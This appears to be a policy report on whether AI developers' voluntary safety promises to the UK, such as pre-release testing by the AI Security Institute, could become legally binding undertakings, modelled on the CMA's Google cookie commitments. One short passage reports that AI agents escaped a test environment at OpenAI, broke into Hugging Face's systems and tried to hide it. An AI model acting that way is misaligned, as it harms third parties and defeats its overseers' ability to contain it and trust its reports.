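# Turning frontier AI developers' voluntary promises to the UK into legally binding undertakings

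## Why are binding promises from AI developers being discussed in the UK?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have made safety promises to the UK government. They made these promises at international summits and in memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of shared intent. The best known is a promise to let a government institute test new models. None of the promises is legally binding, so if a company changes its mind, the government can do little more than complain.

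An undertaking is a legally binding promise that a company gives to a public authority or a court, which can enforce it. Competition and consumer authorities in the UK have accepted undertakings for decades. Interest in giving AI developers' voluntary promises similar force has grown because Labour promised a law on the subject in 2024 and, by the start of December 2026, had not brought one to Parliament.

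### Frontier models and the institute that tests them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier one year may not the next. These models are hard to regulate because they are general-purpose. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) contrasts frontier AI with conventional tools that perform one specific task. A model that can draft a letter can also write software or look for weaknesses in other people's software. Its developer can't list every use in advance, so testers have to probe for what it can do.

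The main task of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is to test new types of model for harmful capabilities, before and after release. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), describes it as the first state-sponsored organisation in the world to focus on the safety of advanced AI. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, and access to leading models before their developers deploy them. Access before deployment matters most for safety, because once a model is released, any warning comes when the public already has it. Developers can't take back the release of an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep its files.

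AISI gets that access by asking for it. A UK public body can force a company to hand something over only if the law gives it the power. Health and safety inspectors can enter a factory because the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lets them, but no Act gives AISI's staff an equivalent right to a model. The Committee says that AISI "is not a regulator". It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

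This worry seemed theoretical until the autumn of 2026. Then Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Later in September, there were reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which Kelly covered in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). AISI had no legal power to make either company submit its models for testing.

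### What an undertaking is, and what it is not

If a developer promised to give AISI every new frontier model four weeks before it went on sale and then didn't, the consequences would depend on the legal form of the promise.

The UK government has signed memoranda of understanding with AI developers. A developer that breaks a promise in one of these faces no legal consequences, though it may suffer some embarrassment.

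An ordinary contract is an exchange that a court will enforce. When a department buys office software and the supplier fails to deliver, the department can sue, usually for the money it has lost. The testing promise would be hard to enforce as a contract, because AISI would struggle to show a financial loss from a test it never ran, and English law generally expects each side to give something in return.

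Licence conditions bind companies that need a licence to trade. Companies that supply electricity to homes, for example, need a licence from Ofgem, the energy regulator. Ofgem can fine a supplier that breaks its licence conditions and, as a last resort, take the licence away. Nobody needs a licence to release an AI model in the UK, so there is no licence to attach conditions to.

A statutory duty applies whether or not a company agrees to it. For example, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to protect the health and safety of its staff, so far as is reasonably practicable, and employers cannot opt out.

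A company negotiates the terms of an undertaking and agrees to them, as it would with a contract. Unlike a memorandum, the undertaking is then legally binding. In 2022, for example, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law, accepted binding promises from Google about its plans to replace tracking cookies in the Chrome browser. If Google had broken them, the CMA could have gone to court. An undertaking binds only the company that gives it, so Google's promises did not bind its rivals.

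Companies usually give undertakings because the authority could otherwise do something they would like less, such as continuing an investigation or blocking a merger. Such a power, which the authority can use if a company refuses to give an undertaking or breaks one, is called a statutory backstop. The CMA had one when it dealt with Google, but AISI has none.

The word "commitments" can confuse newcomers because it has two meanings. In competition law, it means the binding promises that the CMA accepts under section 31A of the Competition Act 1998. AI companies and governments also use it for promises made at summits, which are not legally binding. Calling the summit promises "pledges" helps avoid confusion.

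### From a manifesto promise to no bill

Labour's interest in a testing law began in opposition. In early 2024 Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman, said a Labour government would make it "statutory" for companies to share safety test results, replacing the voluntary deal from the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Kyle argued that legislators and regulators had been "behind the curve" on social media and should not repeat the mistake, Silicon UK reported in *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*.

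In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning the election, it made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, the government's annual statement of its plans for legislation. The bills announced at the time did not include one on AI, as the law firm Linklaters noted in *UK's new government makes moves on AI safety*.

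Kyle, by now technology secretary, went further at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024. According to the news report that Slashdot reposted as *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, the coming AI bill would focus on making voluntary testing agreements legally binding. That is the reporter's paraphrase, though people often cite it as Kyle's promise. In the report, Kyle's own words about the voluntary agreement are that it was "working, it's a good code". The bill would also have turned AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, described the same two aims in *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, citing media reports.

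The two aims are separable, and only the first would have changed what a developer had to do. An arm's-length institute is more independent of ministers, but without the power to demand a model, it still has to ask the developer for access.

Ministers soon became vague about the first aim. Even while they were still promising a bill, it was unclear whether it would oblige any developer to hand over a model. On 21 November 2024 the government told the House of Lords that it would impose binding requirements building on the voluntary commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, 2024). A day later, *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says* (Hersey, 2024) reported that developers might go on submitting models under a voluntary agreement even after AISI gained a basis in statute. In its reply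 to a select committee, the government agreed that the UK needed AI-specific legislation but described AISI's statutory footing as a way to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role", according to SCL's summary, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

Rough found in October 2026 that the government had introduced no legislation on the most powerful AI models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it the power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used that power. Given that emphasis, the power seems to fall some way short of a right to inspect a frontier model before release.

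The department behind the plan, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, no longer exists either. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged it into the business department and moved responsibility for digital policy to the culture department, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department.

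### Pressure to legislate in 2026

In the same month, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. They reached the internet, broke into the systems of the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. In early August Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, as eWEEK reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident.

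Narayan did not publicly commit to any option that autumn. In a letter to another committee chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's party conference, however, Narayan said there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) recounts the minister's argument that the UK lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses human abilities, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country anyway. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that the minister was overstating the legal position. Even if Narayan were right about copyright, the argument would apply only to models built in Britain, whereas AISI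 wants to test models that American companies build at home and sell in Britain.

The fullest case for legislation came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026. This cross-party group of MPs, under the Labour MP Liam Byrne, concluded that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and identified ten gaps:

1. no definition of acceptable harms and levels of risk
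2. no statutory powers to get access to models
3. no independent check on companies' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release
5. no requirement for proof of safety before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate liability and redress
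10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The Committee makes recommendations on each. On model access, it treats the lack of a statutory power as the problem, which calls for a different remedy from a better-drafted memorandum. Its wider programme is also mostly work for Parliament. It suggests that five approaches, none of them undertakings, may be necessary together: targeted legislation and regulation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

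A developer could still promise to close several of the gaps by itself. It could undertake to provide access, admit independent checkers, report incidents or supply safety evidence before a launch. No single company can close the others. Ministers and Parliament have to decide how much risk the public should bear, and a deal between a developer and an authority is a poor way to settle the rights of everyone a model might injure. The Committee also concedes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, which would be a difficulty for both an Act and an undertaking.

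Burnham took up some of these themes on 30 November, before the committee of select committee chairs. In the transcript that Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister sets out four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification of how developers manage risk, and using AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. He did not promise legislation. "Principles are not laws," Khan wrote a day later in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026).

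### Between a pledge and an Act

Prominent proposals from outside government have also called for a regulator. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for one that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of the UK's approach to AI regulation, proposes a flexible regulator that would oversee the most advanced AI development by applying broad principles. Neither plan relies mainly on negotiated undertakings. Kyle's 2024 idea comes closer, since it would have given legal force to promises that companies had already made, though by Act of Parliament.

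An undertaking might bind developers sooner than an Act would. An authority could agree terms with one developer at a time and change them as the technology changed, and the Committee itself wants regulation to become more flexible. But UK authorities have generally obtained undertakings when they had a legal power they could use instead, and the government has not yet taken such a power over frontier models. Undertakings may therefore need an Act of their own first.

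## What have AI developers promised the UK government, and have they kept to it?

The UK government has published memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none includes a promise to let AISI test a model before release. Developers made that promise only in outline, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. They still gave AISI a good deal of early access, until some of it stopped in September 2026.

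The wording of the promises matters because anyone drafting an undertaking would probably start from it. An authority can enforce a clause only if it can tell whom the clause binds, what they have to do, by when, and how to recognise a breach. A promise to give AISI every new frontier model four weeks before it goes on sale meets all four conditions, provided "frontier model" is defined. A promise to work closely with AISI on safety identifies the company but doesn't specify what it must do or by when, so nobody could tell when the company had broken it.

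### The summit pledges

Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open up their models for testing before deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The official record is a chair's statement, the host's summary of what the meeting agreed, which companies do not sign. It left practical details for later, such as which models AISI would see and how long before launch. Governments acknowledged the chair's statement six months later in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

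The core of the promise is still fairly definite, since a company either gives AISI access before launch or it doesn't. In late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly, Politico reported that three of the four developers had not yet provided the agreed access. But the arrangement had no start date, so the three could plausibly say they were late rather than in breach.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which they had drawn up with the UK and South Korean governments. More joined later, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counted 20 signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. The signatories pledged to manage the risks of their frontier models, be accountable for doing so, and be open about how they do it.

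One of these pledges passes all four tests. Each signatory agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's written policy on when a model becomes too dangerous and what the company will do about it. The pledge had named signatories, a document to produce and a deadline, and anyone could check whether the document existed. But each company writes its own framework, so even one with little substance would satisfy the pledge.

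In a stronger-sounding pledge, signatories set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below them. But each company chooses its own thresholds, measures the risk and judges whether its safeguards work, so an authority trying to enforce the pledge would mostly be disputing the company's own judgement.

The pledge on openness has no deadline, and companies need not publish information that would increase risk or reveal too much that is commercially sensitive. Companies also agreed to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their home governments, which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google means the US government. Although the UK co-hosted the summit, the Seoul text gives AISI no particular right to test any company's models.

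Computer Weekly asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the problems with access. DSIT replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### The safety clauses in the memoranda

The memoranda are mainly about economic growth and better public services. All four have "AI opportunities" in the title, and each mentions AISI in a sentence or two.

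Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025. Under it, DSIT and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" through AISI to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and will work together to reduce those risks. The word "will" is firm, but the memorandum does not describe the collaboration, so outsiders cannot measure whether it has continued. Anthropic could arguably keep its word by writing one paper a year with AISI, even if it never showed AISI another unreleased model.

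Cohere is a Canadian developer that sells mostly to businesses. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities*, which the government published on 16 June 2025, Cohere's joint work on AI security "may include exploring research collaborations" with AISI. This wording doesn't commit Cohere even to explore a collaboration. Cohere makes a clearer promise of model access to the fellows on two government schemes for AI talent than to AISI, as it "will provide fellows with access to their latest state-of-the-art models".

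The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 21 July, has the same structure. OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks. The details all follow the words "This may include": expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI, a new programme for sharing technical information, possible research collaborations, and work on safeguards. Access to models is not on the list, and adding it would not commit OpenAI to providing it, because "may include" only introduces examples. OpenAI could do none of the things listed and still keep to the text, provided it collaborated in some other way.

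Google DeepMind's promise is the most specific of the four. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, published on 11 December 2025, describes joint research "with Google DeepMind providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". The clause specifies who gets access and to what, without qualifying the promise with "may". The memorandum lasts for 36 months from the last signature, until about the end of 2028. The memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI have no end date.

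It also names a specific legal entity as the party, Google LLC, and gives its address in Mountain View, California, although Demis Hassabis signed as chief executive of Google DeepMind. The other three use only a trading name such as "OpenAI", which is fine for a statement of intent but would be careless in an undertaking. OpenAI is a group of companies, and an authority would need to know which one had made the promise and whether that company controlled the models.

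"Priority technical access" is still vague. The clause does not specify whom AISI gets priority over, and it does not mention release. If Google gave AISI a model on launch day, an hour before its paying customers, that might count as priority. "Technical access" could mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a version of the model without its safeguards, which testers need in order to see the worst the model can do. The same memorandum promises British scientists "priority access" to Google's scientific tools and names four of them, including AlphaEvolve and AlphaGenome, but it names no models for AISI.

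The memoranda's disclaimers are much clearer than their promises. Those with Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI are each "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", so it would be very hard to argue that any of them is a contract. The last phrase is more useful to someone who wants an undertaking, because it means the memorandum does not interfere with binding agreements the parties may have. Google's version refers to "existing or future" binding agreements.

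Google's memorandum also says that taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competitive process, such as a tender for government work. This is reasonable, since public bodies have to treat bidders fairly, but it removes one possible source of pressure on Google. Signing doesn't help the company win government contracts, and government buyers would find it awkward to hold a lapse against it.

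The government has kept signing memoranda. On 8 June 2026 it published the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026). ElevenLabs is best known for synthetic voices, so its memorandum is unlikely to matter much for testing frontier models.

### AISI's own agreements

AISI has its own arrangements with developers, which probably matter more from day to day than anything ministers sign. Most are unpublished. On the day of the Google DeepMind memorandum, AISI announced a separate research memorandum with the company in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The announcement lists the first topics, such as how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also mentions shared data, joint publications and two years of earlier work together, including on model testing. It does not include the text of the memorandum.

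In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and testing safeguards. The similarly brief announcement, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, describes the research subjects but gives no terms. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the British part of the work in nearly the same words.

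In 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US counterpart, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these agreements "provide for pre-deployment evaluations". No published memorandum with the UK contains similarly explicit wording.

Some developers have gone well beyond their published promises. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that they had worked voluntarily with AISI and CAISI to test and strengthen their safeguards (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). In an earlier description of this work, AISI referred to "deep system access". Giving outsiders that kind of access safely presumably required writing down who could see what, and on which terms. If so, AISI's private agreements may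 be a better starting point for an undertaking than the memoranda.

### Which promises are definite enough to convert?

The table applies the four tests to the main published safety clauses. "Partly" means the clause makes a definite commitment but would need definitions or a timetable before anyone could enforce it.

| Promise | Who must do what | By when | Sign of a breach | Definite enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
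| Bletchley, 2023 | Four developers open models to testing | Before deployment | A launch without a test | Partly |
| Seoul, 2024: safety framework | Each signatory publishes one | February 2025 | No framework | Yes, but the date has passed |
| Seoul, 2024: intolerable risks | Each signatory holds back the model | Whenever risk is too high | Depends on the company's own judgement | No |
| Seoul, 2024: openness | Each signatory explains how it applies the pledges | No date | Unclear, with wide exceptions | No |
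| Anthropic, February 2025 | Anthropic continues research with AISI | No date | Only a complete end to joint work | No |
| Cohere, June 2025 | Cohere may explore research with AISI | No date | None | No |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | OpenAI collaborates, perhaps by expanding its AISI partnership | No date | Only a complete end to joint work | No |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Google LLC gives AISI priority technical access | Within 36 months, no date for each model | A refusal of all access | Partly |

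The only clause that passes outright was about publishing a document, and it has expired. Both clauses on access to models need redrafting. The Bletchley clause has a usable deadline but doesn't specify the kind of access, while Google's promises access without setting a deadline for any particular model. Together they come close to an enforceable promise, but no company has signed a clause that combines them.

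Converting the promises would involve much more than making the existing documents legally binding. If Parliament made OpenAI's memorandum enforceable as it stands, AISI would gain no right to access a model.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Vague wording also makes it hard to say whether companies have kept their promises. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without details of its safety testing. Sixty UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind on 29 August of breaking the Seoul pledges, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). The campaign group PauseAI UK organised their open letter, *Dear Sir Demis* (2025).

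The signatories came from several parties and included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. TIME reported their warning that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, said that safety commitments "without transparency are meaningless".

Google had called the March version experimental. It published safety information some weeks later, which the campaigners thought was far too late. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* treats the matter as a clear breach of promises to governments and the public.

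The parliamentarians have a good case on the purpose of the pledge. People need safety results when they start using a model, and Google's label made no difference to the risks they ran in the meantime. Google has the stronger case on the wording, because the pledge on openness sets no deadline and does not define a release, so a regulator trying to enforce it would have had to invent both. As PauseAI itself acknowledged in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the pledges had no legal force, so the parliamentarians could do little more than ask Google to explain itself.

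### How companies scored on similar pledges

A single dispute shows little about how companies behave in general. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is more systematic, though it covers promises made to the US government rather than the UK's. The researchers, some of them at Stanford University, turned eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed scoring scheme and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed.

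Companies scored 53% on average, and OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%. They did worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average on that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five averaged a little over 50%.

These figures measure only what companies disclosed. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it, perhaps for sensible security reasons, would still score zero. The scores therefore show that outsiders had no evidence that 11 companies had kept their promise, but not that those companies broke it. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. For an undertaking, this would mean a duty to report as well as a duty to act, since an authority relying on press releases would have the same trouble as the researchers.

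The 53% figure is weak evidence about the UK, because the White House commitments covered different subjects and several of the 16 companies have no memorandum with the British government.

### The White House request of September 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, the best argument for the voluntary system was that it worked. In April 2026, AISI published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it also published one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests.

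The trouble began when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. The model launched on 1 September for approved partners only, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Jones reported that Anthropic said the partners were all American for the time being, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to others "as quickly as possible". OpenAI was still cooperating as usual at that point. In the same week, AISI tested its new Astra model, which OpenAI rates as "critical" in cybersecurity capability.

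On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. The official said this was the policy for "every new frontier model" because the developers were American companies.

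Anthropic's actions are clearer than OpenAI's. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access. Kelly described the September launches as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, which would make Opus 5.5 the other one. Politico itself was more cautious, writing that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. The White House asked OpenAI to hold back its new models, but there is no public confirmation that OpenAI did so. Both companies declined to comment, Anthropic to Politico and OpenAI to Bloomberg.

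The timing leaves some doubt about why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order prompted the decision. But the model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported such a request, and most reports describe it as a request rather than an order. The government may have asked privately well before Politico found out. Anthropic may also have chosen to be cautious. In June the US had imposed temporary export restrictions that cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and its sister model, Fable 5, and the company had an obvious interest in avoiding a repeat.

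METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before Anthropic launched it. METR (2026) looked at whether the model could speed up AI research, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR signed it off. These limits don't make the findings wrong, but the evaluation was no substitute for a government institute doing its own tests of the model's hacking abilities.

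AISI could also have tested the underlying model to some extent through Fable 5.1, which went on general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its own tests, explains that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. But Fable 5.1's safeguards block certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, which are the tasks AISI would most want to try. AISI could only have started after the launch, along with everyone else.

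The episode caused concern inside Whitehall and AISI, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears that Washington alone would review frontier AI. The government was calmer in public, with the Cabinet Office telling reporters that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

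That statement also suggests that Anthropic kept its promise, because the company's memorandum commits it to continue a research collaboration, and the government said the collaboration was continuing. Withholding Mythos 5.1 went against the Bletchley arrangement and Anthropic's earlier practice, but it does not appear to have broken any commitment in the memorandum. The same goes for OpenAI, even if it did withhold GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Google DeepMind made the firmest promise of access, and the September reports did not name it as a target of the request.

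On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. People usually describe the interruption as lasting 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, because even if AISI received the model on the day of the reversal, that would have been 40 days after its launch.

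Accounts of the reversal differ. Butcher writes that the US reinstated AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reuters reports, in an article The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), that developers can now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Reuters is probably right, because Britain had no right of access for the White House to reinstate. The White House withdrew an objection, so each company could again decide whether to share a model.

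An undertaking would have given AISI a promise to point to in September, but it would also have needed a term covering what happens if a developer's home government objects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead argue that AISI can no longer take early access for granted and should put more effort into work that doesn't depend on it, such as supporting British firms that test AI systems. If AISI did this, it would lose less the next time a developer withheld early access, but the public would still be using models that no British official had examined before launch.

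## How did the CMA's binding commitments from Google work?

In February 2022 Google made binding commitments to the CMA about third-party cookies, which advertisers use to track people across websites. Google agreed not to remove them from its Chrome browser until the CMA had at least 60 days to examine the final plan. It also agreed to regular reports, supervised tests and an outside monitor. The commitments stayed in force for three years and eight months. Google never removed the cookies, so the 60-day wait, the strictest term, was never tested.

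### Why rivals feared the end of third-party cookies

A cookie is a small piece of information that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads back on later visits. First-party cookies come from the site the person is visiting. Third-party cookies come from other companies whose content, such as an advertisement or a social media button, is embedded in the page. An advertising company with content on thousands of sites can use its cookies to recognise the same person on all of them. That helps advertisers decide whom to show an ad to and how much to pay for the space, and find out whether the person went on to buy anything.

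In January 2020 Google announced that it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome. It planned to replace some of their functions with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of new tools that would not track individuals from site to site. Google said its aim was to improve privacy, and the CMA accepted that the plan might do so.

But Google also sold advertising, and Chrome accounted for around half or more of all page views. Without the cookies, a newspaper or small advertising company would lose its main way of recognising readers, while Google would still know a lot about people from its own services, such as Search and YouTube. If ads on ordinary web pages became less effective, some advertisers might also move their money to search advertising, and Google had more than 90% of the search market.

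The CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022) sets out three main concerns: rivals would lose tracking data while Google kept its own, Google could design the new tools to favour its own advertising business, and Chrome's users might get little real choice over how Google used their data. The CMA also thought that Google's announcements were already doing damage, because other companies did not know what would replace the cookies and could not plan for it.

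### From complaint to acceptance

The CMA received complaints in autumn 2020, including one from a group now called the Movement for an Open Web, which also asked for temporary orders against Google. On 7 January 2021 the CMA opened a formal investigation into a suspected abuse of a dominant position. Dominating a market is legal in the UK, but the Competition Act 1998 prohibits abusing that position. The CMA needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a case, which a former president of the Competition Appeal Tribunal described as "about as low a test as you could have". Once the case was open, the CMA could use its legal powers to demand documents.

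Google soon indicated it was willing to negotiate. The CMA sent it a summary of the competition concerns on 12 February, and Google replied with a draft offer on 31 March and a formal one on 28 May. A public consultation in June drew 45 written responses. Google offered stronger terms in November, and a second consultation drew 29 responses. After minor changes, the CMA accepted the commitments on 11 February 2022 for a term of six years.

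The consultations improved the deal. After respondents queried an exception in Google's first offer that allowed "indirect use" of some personal data for advertising, Google deleted it. The November version also lasted longer and let the CMA raise a wider range of concerns before any removal of the cookies. Google agreed to report on how it had settled each concern, which made it harder to go back on a settlement later.

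The process took 13 months. The CMA did not find that Google had broken the law, and Google admitted no wrongdoing. The CMA had not yet issued a statement of objections, the document that sets out its provisional case against a company.

### What Google had to do

Google was still designing the new tools when it made the commitments, so nobody could specify in advance what a fair result would look like. The commitments therefore dealt mostly with how Google would develop them. The text that Google (2022) offered has a stated purpose, which is to address the CMA's concerns, and five criteria for judging the designs:

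- privacy and compliance with data protection law
- competition in digital advertising
- the effect on publishers and advertisers
- the experience of users, including their control over their data
- technical feasibility and cost

Google only had to take these factors into account, and the commitments did not rank them. A design that was good for privacy but bad for publishers could pass or fail, depending on how the CMA weighed the two. The weighting was therefore a matter of judgement for the CMA, which Google could dispute.

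Until it removed the cookies, Google had to meet the CMA at least once a month. It also had to send a report every quarter and tell the CMA about important changes without being asked. The chief executive or a delegate signed a compliance statement for each report. Google had to report any breach within five working days of becoming aware of it. If the CMA raised a concern and the two sides could not settle it within 20 working days, the CMA could consider reopening its investigation.

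The testing terms are the closest to AISI's work. Google had to try to agree the design of any significant test with the CMA. It also had to share the results with the CMA and publish them in enough detail for other companies to judge them. If the two could not agree on a design, the CMA could say which one it preferred, and Google then had 20 working days to accept it or risk the CMA reopening its investigation. Google could still run other tests in its own way, as long as it gave the CMA notice.

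Google also promised not to design or run the tools in ways that distorted competition by favouring its own advertising services. If a rival gave Chrome confidential information for one purpose, Google could not use it for another. Other promises restricted how Google could use personal data, such as people's Chrome browsing history, to target advertisements. These would have applied only after Chrome stopped supporting third-party cookies, which it never did, so Google never had to change anything to keep them.

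The strictest term was the standstill, which barred Google from removing the cookies until at least 60 days after it told the CMA that it intended to. The CMA could extend the wait to 120 days. One advertising technology company asked for six months because it had few staff to run tests, but the CMA refused, partly because a longer wait might delay useful technology. If Google and the CMA still disagreed when the standstill ended, the CMA could have made Google wait longer only by reopening its investigation and using its statutory powers.

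Google also had to pay for a monitoring trustee, an independent party, to check that it kept some of its promises. The CMA had to approve the trustee and could ask for a replacement if it did the job badly. In March 2022 the CMA approved ING Bank, which has a team that does this kind of work. The trustee monitored the promises on personal data, self-preferencing and circumvention, and its work included reviewing logs of who had used particular datasets inside Google. The CMA supervised the rest, including the tests and the standstill.

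The commitments also bound Alphabet, Google's American parent company, and every other company in the group, so Google could not escape them by moving work from one subsidiary to another. Alphabet and Google LLC appointed an agent in London to receive legal papers, and accepted that English law and the courts of England and Wales would govern the agreement. Without these clauses, the CMA might have had to settle where it could bring a case before it could address a dispute about cookies.

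### The legal powers behind the promises

Three sections of the Competition Act gave Google's commitments legal force. Section 31A lets the CMA accept commitments after it opens an investigation and before it decides whether the company broke the law. The commitments must address the competition concerns the CMA has identified, so it can't use this power to obtain promises on unrelated subjects.

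Under section 31B, the CMA gives something up in return. It has to stop investigating the conduct in question, and it can't issue a decision or a temporary order about it. It can go back to the case only if it has reasonable grounds:

- to believe that circumstances have changed materially since it accepted the commitments
- to suspect that the company has failed to keep one of the terms
- to suspect that the information it relied on was incomplete, false or misleading in an important respect

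Under section 31E, if a company breaks a commitment without a reasonable excuse, the CMA can ask a court to order the company to fix the breach by a set date. The court can make the company, or the officer responsible, pay the costs of the application. Section 31E contains no fine for the breach, though Parliament has since added fines elsewhere in the Act.

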